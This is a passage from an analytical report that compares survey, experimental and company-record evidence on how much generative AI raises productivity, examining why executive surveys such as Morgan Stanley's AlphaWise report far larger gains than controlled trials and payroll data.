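Savings within departments were also mostly modest. Respondents most often reported lower costs in supply chain management, where 41% of those whose organisations used AI for such work saw a reduction. That 41% includes the 28% who put the saving at 10% or less.

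Besides executives, McKinsey's survey included middle managers and staff without management roles, some of whom may not know what affects their employer's profit. The 37% is also a share of respondents, not companies. Large organisations are heavily represented, with more than a third of respondents working for one with revenue above $1 billion.

Computing's *Corporate leaders question returns from heavy AI spending, research* describes similar results from a survey of chief executives by the accounting firm PwC. PwC found that 56% had seen neither higher revenue nor lower costs from AI, while only 12% reported both.

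The most favourable results came from the data company S&P Global, which added questions about AI to its purchasing managers' survey in autumn 2025. The regular survey, which many economists use to follow business conditions, goes to senior executives at private companies (S&P Global, *Impact of AI investment on performance and labor dynamics*, 2025).

*The AI and labor landscape 2026* (De Lima, Johnston and Malin, 2026) reports the results as net balances, meaning the percentage of firms reporting an increase minus the percentage reporting a decrease.

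| Effect of AI | 2024 | 2025 | Expected for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity | +21 | +40 | +59 |
| Revenue | +11 | +22 | +40 |
| Employment | 0 | −5 | −2 |

A productivity balance of +40 doesn't mean that productivity rose by 40%. If 40% of firms each gained 1% and the rest gained nothing, the balance would be +40 and the average gain would be 0.4%. If the same firms each gained 11.5% instead, the balance would still be +40, but the average gain would be 4.6%.

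The public report also leaves unclear which firms these percentages refer to. Only 28% of firms surveyed planned to invest in AI over the following year, so the balances probably describe firms that had already invested in it. The published figures are also slightly inconsistent, because the global productivity balance is +40, while a weighted average of the manufacturing and services balances would fall between +35 and +38. S&P Global may have used different weights or groups of firms for the totals.

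Those doubts aside, about twice as many firms, on balance, reported higher productivity as higher revenue. The finance chiefs' answers lean the same way, so the gap between their perceived gains and revenue probably isn't specific to one questionnaire.

### Established adopters against all firms

AlphaWise's first wave left out companies that had been adopting AI for less than a year, while the central-bank panels and the CFO Survey included companies that don't use it at all. Including non-users lowers the average, but not by enough to explain the gap. About 69% of the firms that Yotzov and colleagues surveyed used AI. If those firms had made all of the gains, the average gain would be 0.42% among users, compared with 0.29% across all firms.

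Counting only companies that had used AI for a year wouldn't raise that number much, because most of the companies using AI were not new to it. In Britain, 61% of firms were using AI between February and April 2025, compared with 71% at the end of the year.

The same adjustment has a larger effect on the finance chiefs' answers. Baslandze and colleagues found that the implied gain in 2025 was one percentage point higher at companies that had invested in AI than at the rest, which puts the implied gain at the companies that invested at about 1%. If those companies also accounted for all of the perceived gain, their average perceived gain would be about 3.1% (1.8 ÷ 0.585).

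It is possible for large gains at a minority of companies to exist alongside a small average. Suppose that the 11% of firms in the central-bank panels that reported some effect had each gained 11.5%:

(0.11 × 11.5%) + (0.89 × 0%) ≈ 1.3%

An investor could then read both that successful adopters gain 11.5% and that the average firm gains 1.3%, and both statements would be true.

But this example doesn't fully reconcile the surveys. The actual average was 0.29%, less than a quarter of 1.3%, because the firms that reported an effect had much smaller gains than 11.5%. The example also works only if AlphaWise interviewed almost none of the many AI users that saw no effect. About 84% of users in the central-bank panels saw no effect, while about 95% of companies in AlphaWise's first wave reported a gain. A one-year rule alone could hardly have screened out so many users.

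AlphaWise may have defined "adopting" AI more strictly than Yotzov and colleagues did, but the bank's public descriptions of the survey don't define the term. Yotzov and colleagues counted a firm as a user if it used any one of several technologies, including tools that write text or make images, so a builder who occasionally asks a chatbot to draft a letter would qualify. If AlphaWise accepted only companies that had rebuilt whole operations around AI, it would have drawn from a much smaller and probably more successful group.

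### Industries chosen because AI should help them

Morgan Stanley's analysts picked industries where they expected AI to make a large difference. That should have raised the averages, but there is little sign of this in the British panel. The table matches AlphaWise's industries with the nearest British categories, which are broader, so carmakers, for example, are matched with all of manufacturing.

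| AlphaWise industry | Nearest category in the British panel | Average gain there over three years |
|---|---|---|
| Transportation (first wave) | Transport and storage | 0.2% |
| Consumer staples distribution and retail (first wave) | Wholesale and retail | 0.1% |
| Real estate (first wave) | Real estate | 0.1% |
| Health care equipment and services (first wave) | Health | 0.2% |
| Autos (first wave) | Manufacturing | 0.5% |
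| Software (second wave) | Information and communications | 0.8% |
| Professional services (second wave) | Professional and scientific | 0.5% |
| Banks (second wave) | Finance and insurance | 0.3% |

The British average across all industries was 0.29%. Four of the five first-wave industries correspond to categories that were below that average, so the choice of industries can't explain why the first wave's average was so high. It might explain a few tenths of a percentage point of the second wave's average.

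The industries also rank in the opposite order. British firms in information and communications reported the largest gains, and retailers some of the smallest. In AlphaWise's survey, the first wave, which included supermarkets and hauliers, reported larger gains than the second, which included software companies and banks. The British order is what one would expect, given how much of each industry's work is done on a computer.

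### Finance directors and AI strategists

The other surveys relied heavily on finance executives. Finance directors and CFOs make up about 64% of respondents in the British panel, and all respondents to the CFO Survey were financial executives. AlphaWise's April interviewees were senior executives who knew their company's AI strategy in detail.

Finance directors see revenue and headcount every month, so they can judge sales per employee well, but they may not notice if the legal team starts reviewing contracts in half the time. An executive responsible for AI strategy will hear about the contracts, but may credit AI with improvements that had other causes and has more reason to want the programme to look successful. If AlphaWise had interviewed both people at the same companies, comparing their answers would show how much the choice of respondent affects the results. None of the surveys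 published such a comparison.

Requiring respondents to know their company's AI strategy also excludes companies that don't have one. De Lima and colleagues cite a separate survey of organisations investing in AI, in which only 44% of those with at least 10,000 employees reported a clear, documented AI strategy. Smaller organisations were less likely to have such formal arrangements. This requirement could therefore have filtered AlphaWise's sample more strictly than the one-year rule did.

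Respondents to the same survey estimated that only 37% of the past year's AI initiatives were live and delivering value. A company with a well-organised AI programme probably does better, and would also find it easier to find an executive who could describe the results.

### Question wording and time period

Executives asked about "productivity" may think of time saved, but revenue per worker includes extra output only if it is sold. The CFO Survey gives the best available estimate of how much this difference matters, because the same people answered both kinds of question. Their average gain was 0.6% in revenue per worker and 1.8% in perceived output per worker.

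If AlphaWise's wording had a similar effect, an average of 11.5% would correspond to a gain of just under 4% in revenue per worker. That is much more plausible, but still far above the finance chiefs' 0.6%. The estimate is rough because AlphaWise's question may have been looser than the CFO Survey's, which defined labour productivity as output per worker.

The answer options may have influenced executives too, because people who are unsure of a number often pick one near the middle of the range they are offered. The CFO Survey's highest option was "more than 10%", while Morgan Stanley published AlphaWise's results in bands that go up to "more than 20%". If AlphaWise's respondents saw those bands when they answered, a gain of 10% would have looked more ordinary to them than to executives in the CFO Survey, because it was at the top of the lowest positive band rather than just below the highest.

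The difference in time periods makes the gap harder to explain. Yotzov and colleagues asked about a three-year period that included nearly all of the 12 months covered by AlphaWise's first wave. A firm that gained 11.5% in one of those years should have reported a gain of at least about that much over all three, unless AI had lowered its productivity in the other two.

The dates of the surveys don't explain the difference either. Executives answered the central-bank panels and the CFO Survey between November 2025 and January 2026, after AlphaWise's first wave and before its second. AI improved quickly during those months, but the averages were high in both AlphaWise waves and low in the two surveys between them.

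### Verified panels and the problem of impostors

Some people pretend to be executives to take part in paid online surveys. Yotzov and colleagues cite Chandler and Paolacci (2017), who put the share of impostors as high as 80% in some paid surveys of specific groups.

The share can be that high even if nearly everyone is honest. Suppose a survey company screens 10,000 people to find senior executives, and only 100 of them are. If 4% of the other 9,900 lie about their job, 396 impostors get in. They outnumber the real executives about four to one, although about 96% of the people screened told the truth. The problem gets worse the rarer the group a survey is looking for, and executives at companies with a year's experience of AI are rare.

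An impostor has no company to report on and would have to guess. Having just claimed to know a company's AI strategy in detail, they would be unlikely to answer that AI made no difference. Impostors could therefore produce an average near 10% and very few zeros.

None of this shows that AlphaWise's sample contained impostors. Morgan Stanley hasn't published AlphaWise's recruitment methods, which may be as careful as the Atlanta Fed's. Until it does, the 80% figure is a reason to ask about those methods, but not enough to discount the result.

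British executives reported larger than average job losses in both AlphaWise waves, and British firms reported the largest losses in the central-bank panels. This is slightly reassuring, because the three results would be less likely to agree if most respondents had been guessing.

The verified panels also have weaknesses. Only the American and British central-bank surveys are described as unpaid, so the contrast with paid surveys may not hold in all four countries. More than half of the CFO Survey's recently active members didn't answer the questions on AI, and those who did may have been more interested in the subject. If so, the true average would be lower than 1.8%, and the gap with AlphaWise would be wider.

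### How much of the gap is left

The adjustments that the published data allow can be put in order, from the broadest measure to the one most like AlphaWise's.

| Measure | Period | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Sales per employee, all firms in the central-bank panels | Three years | 0.29% |
| The same, if firms that use AI made all the gains | Three years | 0.4% |
| Implied revenue per worker, all firms in the CFO Survey | One year | 0.6% |
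| The same, firms that invested in AI | One year | About 1% |
| Perceived output per worker, all firms in the CFO Survey | One year | 1.8% |
| The same, if firms that invested in AI made all the gains | One year | 3.1% |
| AlphaWise, second wave | One year | 9.6% |
| AlphaWise, first wave | One year | 11.5% |

Changing the question and leaving out companies that haven't invested in AI raises the average about tenfold, from 0.29% to 3.1%. AlphaWise's two averages are still three to four times higher than that. The choice of industries explains little of the remaining gap, and the time period explains none of it. The most likely causes are AlphaWise's stricter selection of successful adopters, respondents with a stake in the AI programme, and a looser idea of productivity. The published data aren't enough to separate the effects of these three causes.

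For an ordinary company, the finance chiefs' figures are a better guide than AlphaWise's, because they come from a panel with a known source and response rate, and the researchers published their questions. A company that has invested in AI might expect its executives to perceive a productivity gain of around 3% in a year, and perhaps a third of that gain to appear in revenue per worker. AlphaWise's averages may be accurate for a group of unusually committed adopters, but other companies can't tell whether they belong to that group unless Morgan Stanley publishes more about how it found its respondents.

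Yotzov and colleagues plan to repeat their AI questions twice a year, so they could easily test what explains the remaining gap. They could put AlphaWise's exact productivity question to the firms in their panels that have used AI for more than a year. If those executives also answered about 10%, the wording would be the main cause of the gap. If they answered 2% or 3%, the cause would be AlphaWise's choice of companies and respondents.

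## What controlled experiments found

In controlled experiments, AI has cut the time people need for a short writing task by 40%, but it has also slowed experienced programmers by 19% while they believed it was speeding them up. Researchers got both results by comparing similar work done with and without AI, which executives answering a survey can rarely do. But most experiments measure individual tasks, and a company that saves 30% of the time on some of its tasks may end up with only 2% more output.

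### Separating AI's effect from the people who use it

Workers who get an AI tool first often differ from the rest in ways that would affect their productivity anyway. Random assignment removes this problem. If 500 of 1,000 clerks are chosen at random to get the tool, the two groups will have about the same skill, experience and enthusiasm on average. If their productivity later differs by more than chance would explain, the tool must be the cause.

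Companies rarely assign a new tool at random, but they often introduce it gradually, which gives researchers something close to an experiment. Suppose Ana gets the tool in November and Ben gets it in January. By the end of December, Ana has gone from solving 2.0 customer problems an hour to 2.4, while Ben has gone from 2.0 to 2.1. Ben's improvement shows roughly what would have happened to Ana without the tool, so the tool's effect is 0.3 problems an hour, or 15% of her starting rate. This works only if the order in which people get the tool is unrelated to how much they would have improved without it.

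Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, used such a staggered rollout to study 5,172 customer support agents at a large American software company. The tool suggested replies during chats, and most agents who got it did so in late 2020 and early 2021. The estimated gain depended heavily on the method. Agents with the tool solved 2.5 problems an hour, 47% more than the 1.7 solved by agents who never got it. But the agents who got the tool were already solving 2.0 an hour before they had it, so the gain over their own earlier rate was 25%. After the researchers also allowed for the time of year and agents' growing experience, the estimate fell to 15%.

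Managers decided who trained when, so they could have favoured agents who were about to improve. According to the company that made the tool, the managers mainly tried to keep enough people answering chats. The results were similar when the researchers used only the date each team got its first user, and in a small pilot for which the company had picked about 22 agents at random.

The extra speed did not reduce quality on average. Customer satisfaction and the share of chats that ended with a solved problem barely changed. Less skilled agents gained about 30%, while the best agents gained very little speed and the quality of their chats fell slightly.

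Noy and Zhang, in *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, ran a randomized online experiment in early 2023. They gave 453 professionals, including marketers, consultants and managers, writing tasks of 20 to 30 minutes, such as press releases and delicate emails. Half could use ChatGPT for their second task. That group finished 11 minutes sooner than the others, who took 27 minutes on average, and evaluators who didn't know who had used AI rated the group's work 18% higher.

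The tasks suited ChatGPT unusually well because they needed no knowledge of a particular company and little factual accuracy. A third of the people with access to ChatGPT reported handing in its first answer unedited. In most jobs somebody would have to check that answer, so Noy and Zhang expect somewhat smaller savings in ordinary work.

### Programmers who thought they were faster

The best evidence on how badly people can judge their own speed comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) paid 16 software developers $150 an hour to work on projects they knew well. On average, the developers had spent five years on their project, which had more than a million lines of code.

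The developers listed real jobs, such as fixing bugs, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly decided whether the developer could use AI for each job. The order matters because AI can inflate other measures of output, since a developer can write longer code or split one job into three without getting more done.

The developers completed 246 tasks between February and June 2025 and were allowed to use AI on 136 of them. On those, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models, which were among the best available at the time.

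| | Effect of AI on time per job | A job that takes 100 minutes without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% | 61 minutes |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | −38% | 62 minutes |
| Developers' forecast | −24% | 76 minutes |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% | 80 minutes |
| Measured effect | +19% | 119 minutes |

The size of the slowdown is uncertain because the study had only 16 developers. The 95% confidence interval runs from a 2% slowdown to a 39% slowdown, so AI may have slowed them only slightly, but the 20% time saving they believed they had gained is far outside that range.

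The developers were fairly good at predicting which jobs would take longest, but they misjudged how AI affected their speed, even after weeks of using it. Some said the work took less effort with AI, which might explain why it felt faster, although Becker and colleagues found no clear evidence that the reduced effort contributed to the slowdown.

Screen recordings showed that when AI was allowed, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. The work took longer with AI allowed, but its quality was similar.

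Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to all programming. These developers knew their code so well that they had little to learn from AI, and the AI lacked the unwritten knowledge they had built up over years. AI could have saved a lot of time on a small new project or in unfamiliar code.

The developers' misjudgement matters more for Morgan Stanley's survey than the slowdown does. A manager who asked them about AI would have heard that it saved them a fifth of their time, although their output per hour had fallen by about 16% (1 ÷ 1.19 ≈ 0.84). The trial took place within the 12 months that executives in AlphaWise's first wave looked back on. It shows that sincere and experienced people can get even the direction of AI's effect wrong, though it doesn't show that staff at those executives' companies made the same mistake.

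### How newer tools changed the picture

METR started a follow-up in August 2025. By then, many developers were using AI agents that can carry out a whole programming job with little help. The follow-up covered more than 800 tasks by 57 developers, 10 of whom had taken part in the original trial. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains why it produced less reliable data than the original.

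| | Effect of AI on time per task | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Follow-up, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Follow-up, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both follow-up results are consistent with AI having made no difference. But METR (2026) thinks the true savings were probably larger, because the developers who relied most on AI were the least willing to take part. Some refused to do half their work without it at a reduced rate of $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants also said they held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI.

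An experiment can miss most of AI's benefit if developers hold back the tasks it speeds up most. For example, if AI would cut the time for six of ten equally long tasks by 5% and for the other four by 60%, the average saving would be 27%, but a developer who submitted only the first six would show a saving of 5%. Some developers also worked on something else while an agent was running, which made it difficult to track the time spent on each task.

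The follow-up is therefore weak evidence for any particular time saving, but better evidence that the 19% slowdown no longer describes this kind of work, as METR believes. The tools have kept improving since. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that publicly available models are quickly getting better at work relevant to AI research and development, and that their abilities are becoming harder to measure.

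METR has since tried a design in which nobody has to work without AI. In the pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants all had eight hours to make the same program run faster, and the researchers randomly gave them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others got in eight. Assigning a single task also kept participants from holding any back. But the 1.8-fold speed-up compares two AI models on one programming problem, so it isn't comparable to the 19% slowdown or Morgan Stanley's 8–12%.

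Workers' estimates of their gains from AI have risen faster than the gains researchers have measured by comparing work with and without it. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, who typically said that AI let them do their tasks three times as fast. They gave lower estimates for the value of their work, which they said had become 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. The two estimates can differ because AI makes it easy to do things that weren't worth doing before. For example, a researcher might build a dashboard in an hour instead of a week and count the week as saved, even though nobody needed the dashboard.

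Even the lower figures may be too high. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported smaller gains in value than any other group in the survey. Seven people reported at least tenfold gains in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect published work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

### Quality and rework in online retail

The strongest recent trials in ordinary workplaces come from online retail, which is close to consumer staples distribution and retail, one of AlphaWise's ten industry groups. Researchers published their latest results in 2026, but the trials ran in 2023 and 2024 with much weaker models than companies use now.

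*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 5,940 fairly new customer service agents at the Chinese company Alibaba. For four weeks, a randomly chosen half had an AI assistant that drafted a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a proposed solution. Agents could send the draft, edit it or ignore it.

| | Effect of having the assistant | Effect of using it in every chat |
|---|---|---|
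| Time to identify the problem | −8.2% | −32.3% |
| Length of the whole chat | −1.1% | −4.2% |
| Customer rating, on a five-point scale | +0.04 | +0.18 |
| Customers returning with the same problem within three days | No clear change | No clear change |

The 32.3% saving shrank to 4.2% because identifying the problem took only about 36 seconds of a chat that lasted nearly eight minutes. Much of the remaining time went on things the assistant couldn't speed up, such as getting approval from a seller. The 4.2% then shrank to 1.1% because agents used the assistant in only about 29% of their chats on an average day (0.042 × 0.29 ≈ 0.012).

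Repeat contacts measure rework, and 38% of customers already came back within three days. The AI assistant made the service more pleasant but didn't solve more problems. Among the fifth of agents with the highest previous ratings, access to it lowered ratings by 0.28 points and slightly increased repeat contacts. Those who used it spent longer away from each customer, so Ni and colleagues suspect that it disrupted their routine of handling several chats at once.

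The effect on speed was far smaller than the 15% that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found for similar work. The agents in their study handled technical problems in chats of about 40 minutes, with an AI assistant that helped throughout. A company that runs short, standardised chats has no good reason to expect a 15% gain.

In *Generative AI and Sales Productivity*, Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) measured sales instead of time in seven randomized trials at a large international shopping platform. A chatbot that answered questions before a purchase raised sales by up to 16.3%. Better handling of search queries and AI-written product descriptions raised them by about 2% to 3%, and the researchers detected no effect in advertising. Customers didn't return more products or give lower ratings, so the extra sales do not seem to have come from misleading them.

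These results are better measures of business value than time saved, because prices and the other inputs the researchers observed stayed the same, but they don't mean that the whole platform sold 16.3% more. Fang and colleagues put the combined value of the four successful uses at about $5 per customer a year, or roughly 6% of one year's growth in revenue per user in global online retail. Managers had picked the uses that looked most promising. Some researchers on each retail paper worked for the companies they studied, and two of Fang's team were consultants to the platform.

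### From a task to a company

A saving on one task becomes a gain for the company only after several other things have reduced it:

company gain ≈ time saved per task × share of users' hours spent on such tasks × share of staff using the tool × share of freed time turned into output

The example below is a company with 1,000 staff who each work 40 hours a week. The inputs are assumptions, chosen to be unremarkable. The 30% saving is below what Noy and Zhang measured on tasks that suited ChatGPT, and the other inputs describe a company where AI is common but not universal.

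| Step | Assumption | Hours a week | Share of all hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| All staff | 1,000 people | 40,000 | 100% |
| Staff who use the tool | Half | 20,000 | 50% |
| Their time on tasks it helps with | A quarter | 5,000 | 12.5% |
| Time saved on those tasks | 30% | 1,500 | 3.75% |
| Saved time that becomes extra output | Half | 750 | 1.9% |

The company's output rises by about 1.9%. That is close to the 1.8% that American finance chiefs perceived in 2025, but other reasonable assumptions would give 1% or 4%, so the match is not evidence that either number is right.

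AI saves its users 30% of their time on the tasks it helps with, which is 7.5% of their total working time and 3.75% of the working time of all employees. An executive who considers only the people who use AI would give a figure close to the bottom of Morgan Stanley's 8–12% range, even though the company produced less than 2% more.

This company could reach a 10% gain only if several inputs were high together. Even if all its staff used the tool, the gain would double to just 3.75%.

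| Input | Ordinary case | Wide use of AI | Much better tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time saved per task | 30% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of users' hours on such tasks | 25% | 40% | 30% |
| Share of staff using the tool | 50% | 80% | 75% |
| Share of freed time turned into output | 50% | 80% | 75% |
| **Company gain** | **1.9%** | **10.2%** | **10.1%** |

A software or consulting firm could plausibly reach these levels, especially with the agents available in late 2026. A haulier or supermarket chain seems much less likely to. If a fifth of a haulier's staff work at a desk, all of them use AI, and no freed time is wasted, the middle column's 40% saving on 40% of hours would gain the company only 3.2%. Yet AlphaWise's first wave, which reported the larger gains, included the industries with many drivers and shop workers.

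Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a study of an AI tool that suggested routes to taxi drivers and cut the time they spent looking for passengers by 5%. That saving applies to only one part of a driver's day, so it would need the same multiplication.

A trial that measures the effect of having access to a tool, like the one that found 1.1% at Alibaba, already includes people who don't use it, so multiplying its result by the share of users would adjust for non-users twice. To estimate output per hour, the last input should include freed hours that the company stops paying for, as in the claims office described earlier.

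### Gains and losses that experiments miss

The multiplication assumes that people keep doing the same tasks in the same way. Companies might gain more from changing who does what. In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, researchers randomly assigned 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble to develop product ideas alone or with a colleague, and with or without AI. People working alone with AI did as well as teams without it. A company that then assigned one person to such work instead of two would halve the labour, but an experiment that gives AI to existing teams would not measure that saving.

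Finding ways to reorganise work around AI is a skill that companies can learn from each other. *Mapping AI into Production* reports an experiment with 515 fast-growing startups, in which researchers told some of them how other firms had reorganised their work around AI. Those startups found 44% more uses for AI than the others. This is one of the few experiments to compare whole companies instead of workers inside one company, but finding more uses for AI doesn't by itself show that output rose.

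Calculations based on time saved also miss the value of new services. Before the shopping platform introduced its chatbot, it offered no live help to people deciding what to buy. The chatbot saved no staff time because no staff had been doing the job, so such a calculation would have put its value at zero.

Short trials may also miss what people learn. The support agents studied by Brynjolfsson and colleagues improved a little more in their second month with the tool and then kept the gain. During outages, they still worked faster than they had before using the tool, apparently because they had learned from its suggestions. But Becker and colleagues saw no clear improvement during the developers' first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor.

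Other omissions make experiments overstate AI's benefits. A worker who finishes sooner may pass the work on to a colleague who is already busy. *Vibe Coding (2026)*, a review of research on AI programming, cites records from 22,000 developers in which individual gains persisted, but the time spent reviewing code and the number of bugs per developer grew several times faster. If reviewers can check only 100 changes a week, a team that writes 130 will still release 100, and unreviewed changes will pile up.

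Competition can also cancel a gain. If a shop's chatbot wins customers from a rival, the shop sells more per worker but the rival sells less. If the rival then buys the same chatbot, both may return to their original sales while also paying for the chatbot. Fang and colleagues compared customers of a single platform, so their trials could not detect this.

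## What company records show

Company records show that AI can greatly increase how much work people start, but the gains are much smaller by the time the work is finished, sold or used. At one software company, developers roughly doubled the number of code changes they submitted. Across a far larger group of programmers, coding activity rose by as much as 180%, but releases of finished software rose by only 30%. Among European companies that adopted AI, output per worker rose by about 4%, half the low end of Morgan Stanley's 8–12% range.

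Even good records can't show what a company would have produced without AI, so much depends on whom researchers compare the AI users with.

### A company that doubled its code changes

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their productivity with AI within 12 months. The company would measure this in pull requests, proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before accepting. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) used the company's records to follow 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

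The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. To estimate how much of this increase was due to AI, the researchers compared each developer's change after starting to use AI with the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same in those months. Their main estimate is that AI raised a developer's output by 46% at April 2026 levels of use. About 12% came when the developer started using AI, and the rest built up with further use.

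| How the increase is measured | Increase in pull requests per developer |
|---|---|
| Raw change, early 2025 to April 2026 | 109% |
| Main estimate, at April 2026 levels of use | 46% |
| Average over all months with AI, simplest comparison | 42% |
| The same, allowing for changes that affected everyone in a given month | 22% |
| Compared only with developers who hadn't yet adopted AI | 14% to 18% |

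The lowest estimates could plausibly be due to chance. The researchers think these estimates are too low because they attribute much of the company-wide surge in early 2026 to general changes over time instead of AI. But the main estimate could be too high. It is based on developers with more accumulated AI-written code submitting more pull requests, and busy developers accumulate more of that code simply by doing more work.

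The developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, because the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Longer hours explained at most a fifth of the increase. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change, a rough sign of faulty code, did not rise.

However, the share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68% between early 2025 and April 2026, while the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. The company's total number of pull requests also tripled, so the number with no human review rose about ninefold. This makes a steady reversal rate less reassuring, because someone has to notice a fault before anyone can reverse the change.

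The company's spending on its main AI tool, Claude Code, rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. That is about $19 per pull request, which is cheap if the change is worth having. The researchers could not measure what the changes were worth to customers or how they affected revenue.

AI raised output by 44% in code projects started since 2022. The estimate for older projects was 12%, too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The difference fits METR's early-2025 trial, in which AI slowed programmers working on mature projects. A bank with decades-old systems should therefore expect a smaller gain than this company got. Because the company was enthusiastic about AI and put no limit on its use, He and colleagues treat their result as closer to an upper limit than an industry average.

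### How a 180% gain becomes 30%

A pull request is several steps away from a product. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed the later steps in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*. They used public records from more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, and Microsoft's data on who used its AI tools. They matched each new AI user with a developer who had been similarly active exactly a year earlier. Comparing them with developers in the same year would have been less reliable, because some apparent non-users were probably using AI privately.

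Developers save their work in small bundles called commits, group commits into pull requests, and then publish a release, a numbered version that others can install. The researchers estimated separate effects for AI that completes code as a developer types, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work on their own.

| Increase in | Autocomplete | Agents alongside the developer | Agents working alone | Total |
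|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 658% | 1,628% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | 179% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | 148% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | 53% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | not measured | 30% |

The 180% figure is the rounded total for commits. It adds up effects on different developers, some of whom started using autocomplete in 2022 and others agents in 2025. Demirer and colleagues did not observe any one group going from no AI to 180% more commits.

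The figure also averages individual percentage changes, so a developer who goes from one commit a week to two counts as much as one who goes from 20 to 40. The least active quarter of developers had the largest increase, making 217% more commits when working alongside agents, while the most active quarter made 62% more. Weighting each quarter by its usual number of commits gives an overall increase of about 70%, compared with the 109% in the table.

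Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) found a much smaller effect in *Who is using AI to code?*, which used commits by 160,000 developers. They estimated that AI writes 29% of new Python functions in the United States, and that this has raised programmers' code contributions by 3.6%. Demirer and colleagues' figure should be higher because they measured people who had taken up a particular tool, many of them keen users of the newest agents.

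Demirer and colleagues explain the drop from commits to releases with a model of bottlenecks. Each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human work, such as reviewing and testing. Suppose AI multiplies the output of one stage by A, while the human work at the next stage stays the same. The output of the next stage then grows by a factor of

G = [θ × A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

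Here θ measures how strongly the next stage depends on the previous stage's output, and σ measures how easily more of that output can make up for a shortage of human work. If σ is close to zero, extra code is almost useless without extra reviewing. The best fit to the autocomplete results is about 0.75 for θ and 0.25 for σ, which makes ρ equal to −3.

Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28. Applying the formula at each stage in turn gives the gains in the last column.

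| Stage | Measured gain from autocomplete | Gain from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | (starting point) |
| Files changed | 51% | 54% |
| Commits | 36% | 30% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 19% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 13% |
| Releases | 10% | 9% |

With these values, an unlimited supply of code would raise releases by only 9.5%, compared with 9.1% for the 3.28-fold increase. A company in this position would gain almost nothing from writing code even faster, but it could gain a lot from faster review and testing. The close fit is only modest support for the model, because the researchers chose the two values to match these same results. Better support is that agents that work alongside developers, which also help with later stages, raised releases by twice as much as autocomplete did.

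The 30% figure for releases is less certain than the figures for earlier stages. Most developers had published nothing in the 11 weeks before they adopted AI, so the researchers had to leave them out. The results also varied by tool. Claude Code users published 29% more releases, while two other tools had effects close to zero.

Developers may also take up new tools just as they begin a busy period. To check this, the researchers looked at developers who adopted Docker, a programming tool that doesn't use AI, and found a lasting 23% rise in commits. Docker may have caused some of that increase, but the result suggests that part of the rise after adopting AI would have happened anyway.

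### More apps, but not more use

Developers released 30,000 to 50,000 new apps a month on Apple's App Store from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. But Demirer and colleagues, who measured use by counting ratings, found no increase in the total number that each month's new apps received in their first three months. Downloads of new apps were roughly flat on Google's Play Store, and downloads of new extensions for the Chrome browser continued an earlier decline.

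The new apps may be worse, or people may have no more time for apps than before. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from 79% to 86% during 2025. But if the number of new apps doubled while the share with at least ten ratings fell from 21% to 14%, a third more apps would still reach ten ratings. Some of those could suit their users better than the apps they had before, even if total use stayed the same. Such figures therefore don't establish Demirer and colleagues' conclusion that the extra apps did not match people's tastes better.

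App stores are also a poor guide to the software that banks and retailers write for their own staff. Much of the improvement in software development that executives described to AlphaWise could come from internal systems that never appear in an app store. Internal software can go unused too, but the public data don't show how often.

### Pay and hours in Denmark

The most detailed records outside software come from Denmark, where researchers can link workers' survey answers to official data on their pay and hours. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) links these sources for 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces, in 11 occupations that AI chatbots seemed likely to affect, including accountants, software developers and teachers. It compares workers who used chatbots with similar workers who didn't, before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. It also compares workplaces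 that encouraged chatbot use with those that didn't.

Humlum and Vestergaard found that by December 2024, chatbots had made no detectable difference to earnings or hours, and their estimates ruled out average effects above 2%. They also found no detectable difference for people who used chatbots every day or for those who reported large benefits. An earlier version of the study had the same main result but ruled out effects above 1%, as FlowingData (2025) reported.

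Workers did report saving time, but even in the most supportive workplaces, which encouraged chatbots, provided them and trained staff to use them, only 19% of workers said they saved more than an hour a day. An hour is 12.5% of an eight-hour day, just above the top of Morgan Stanley's 8–12% range.

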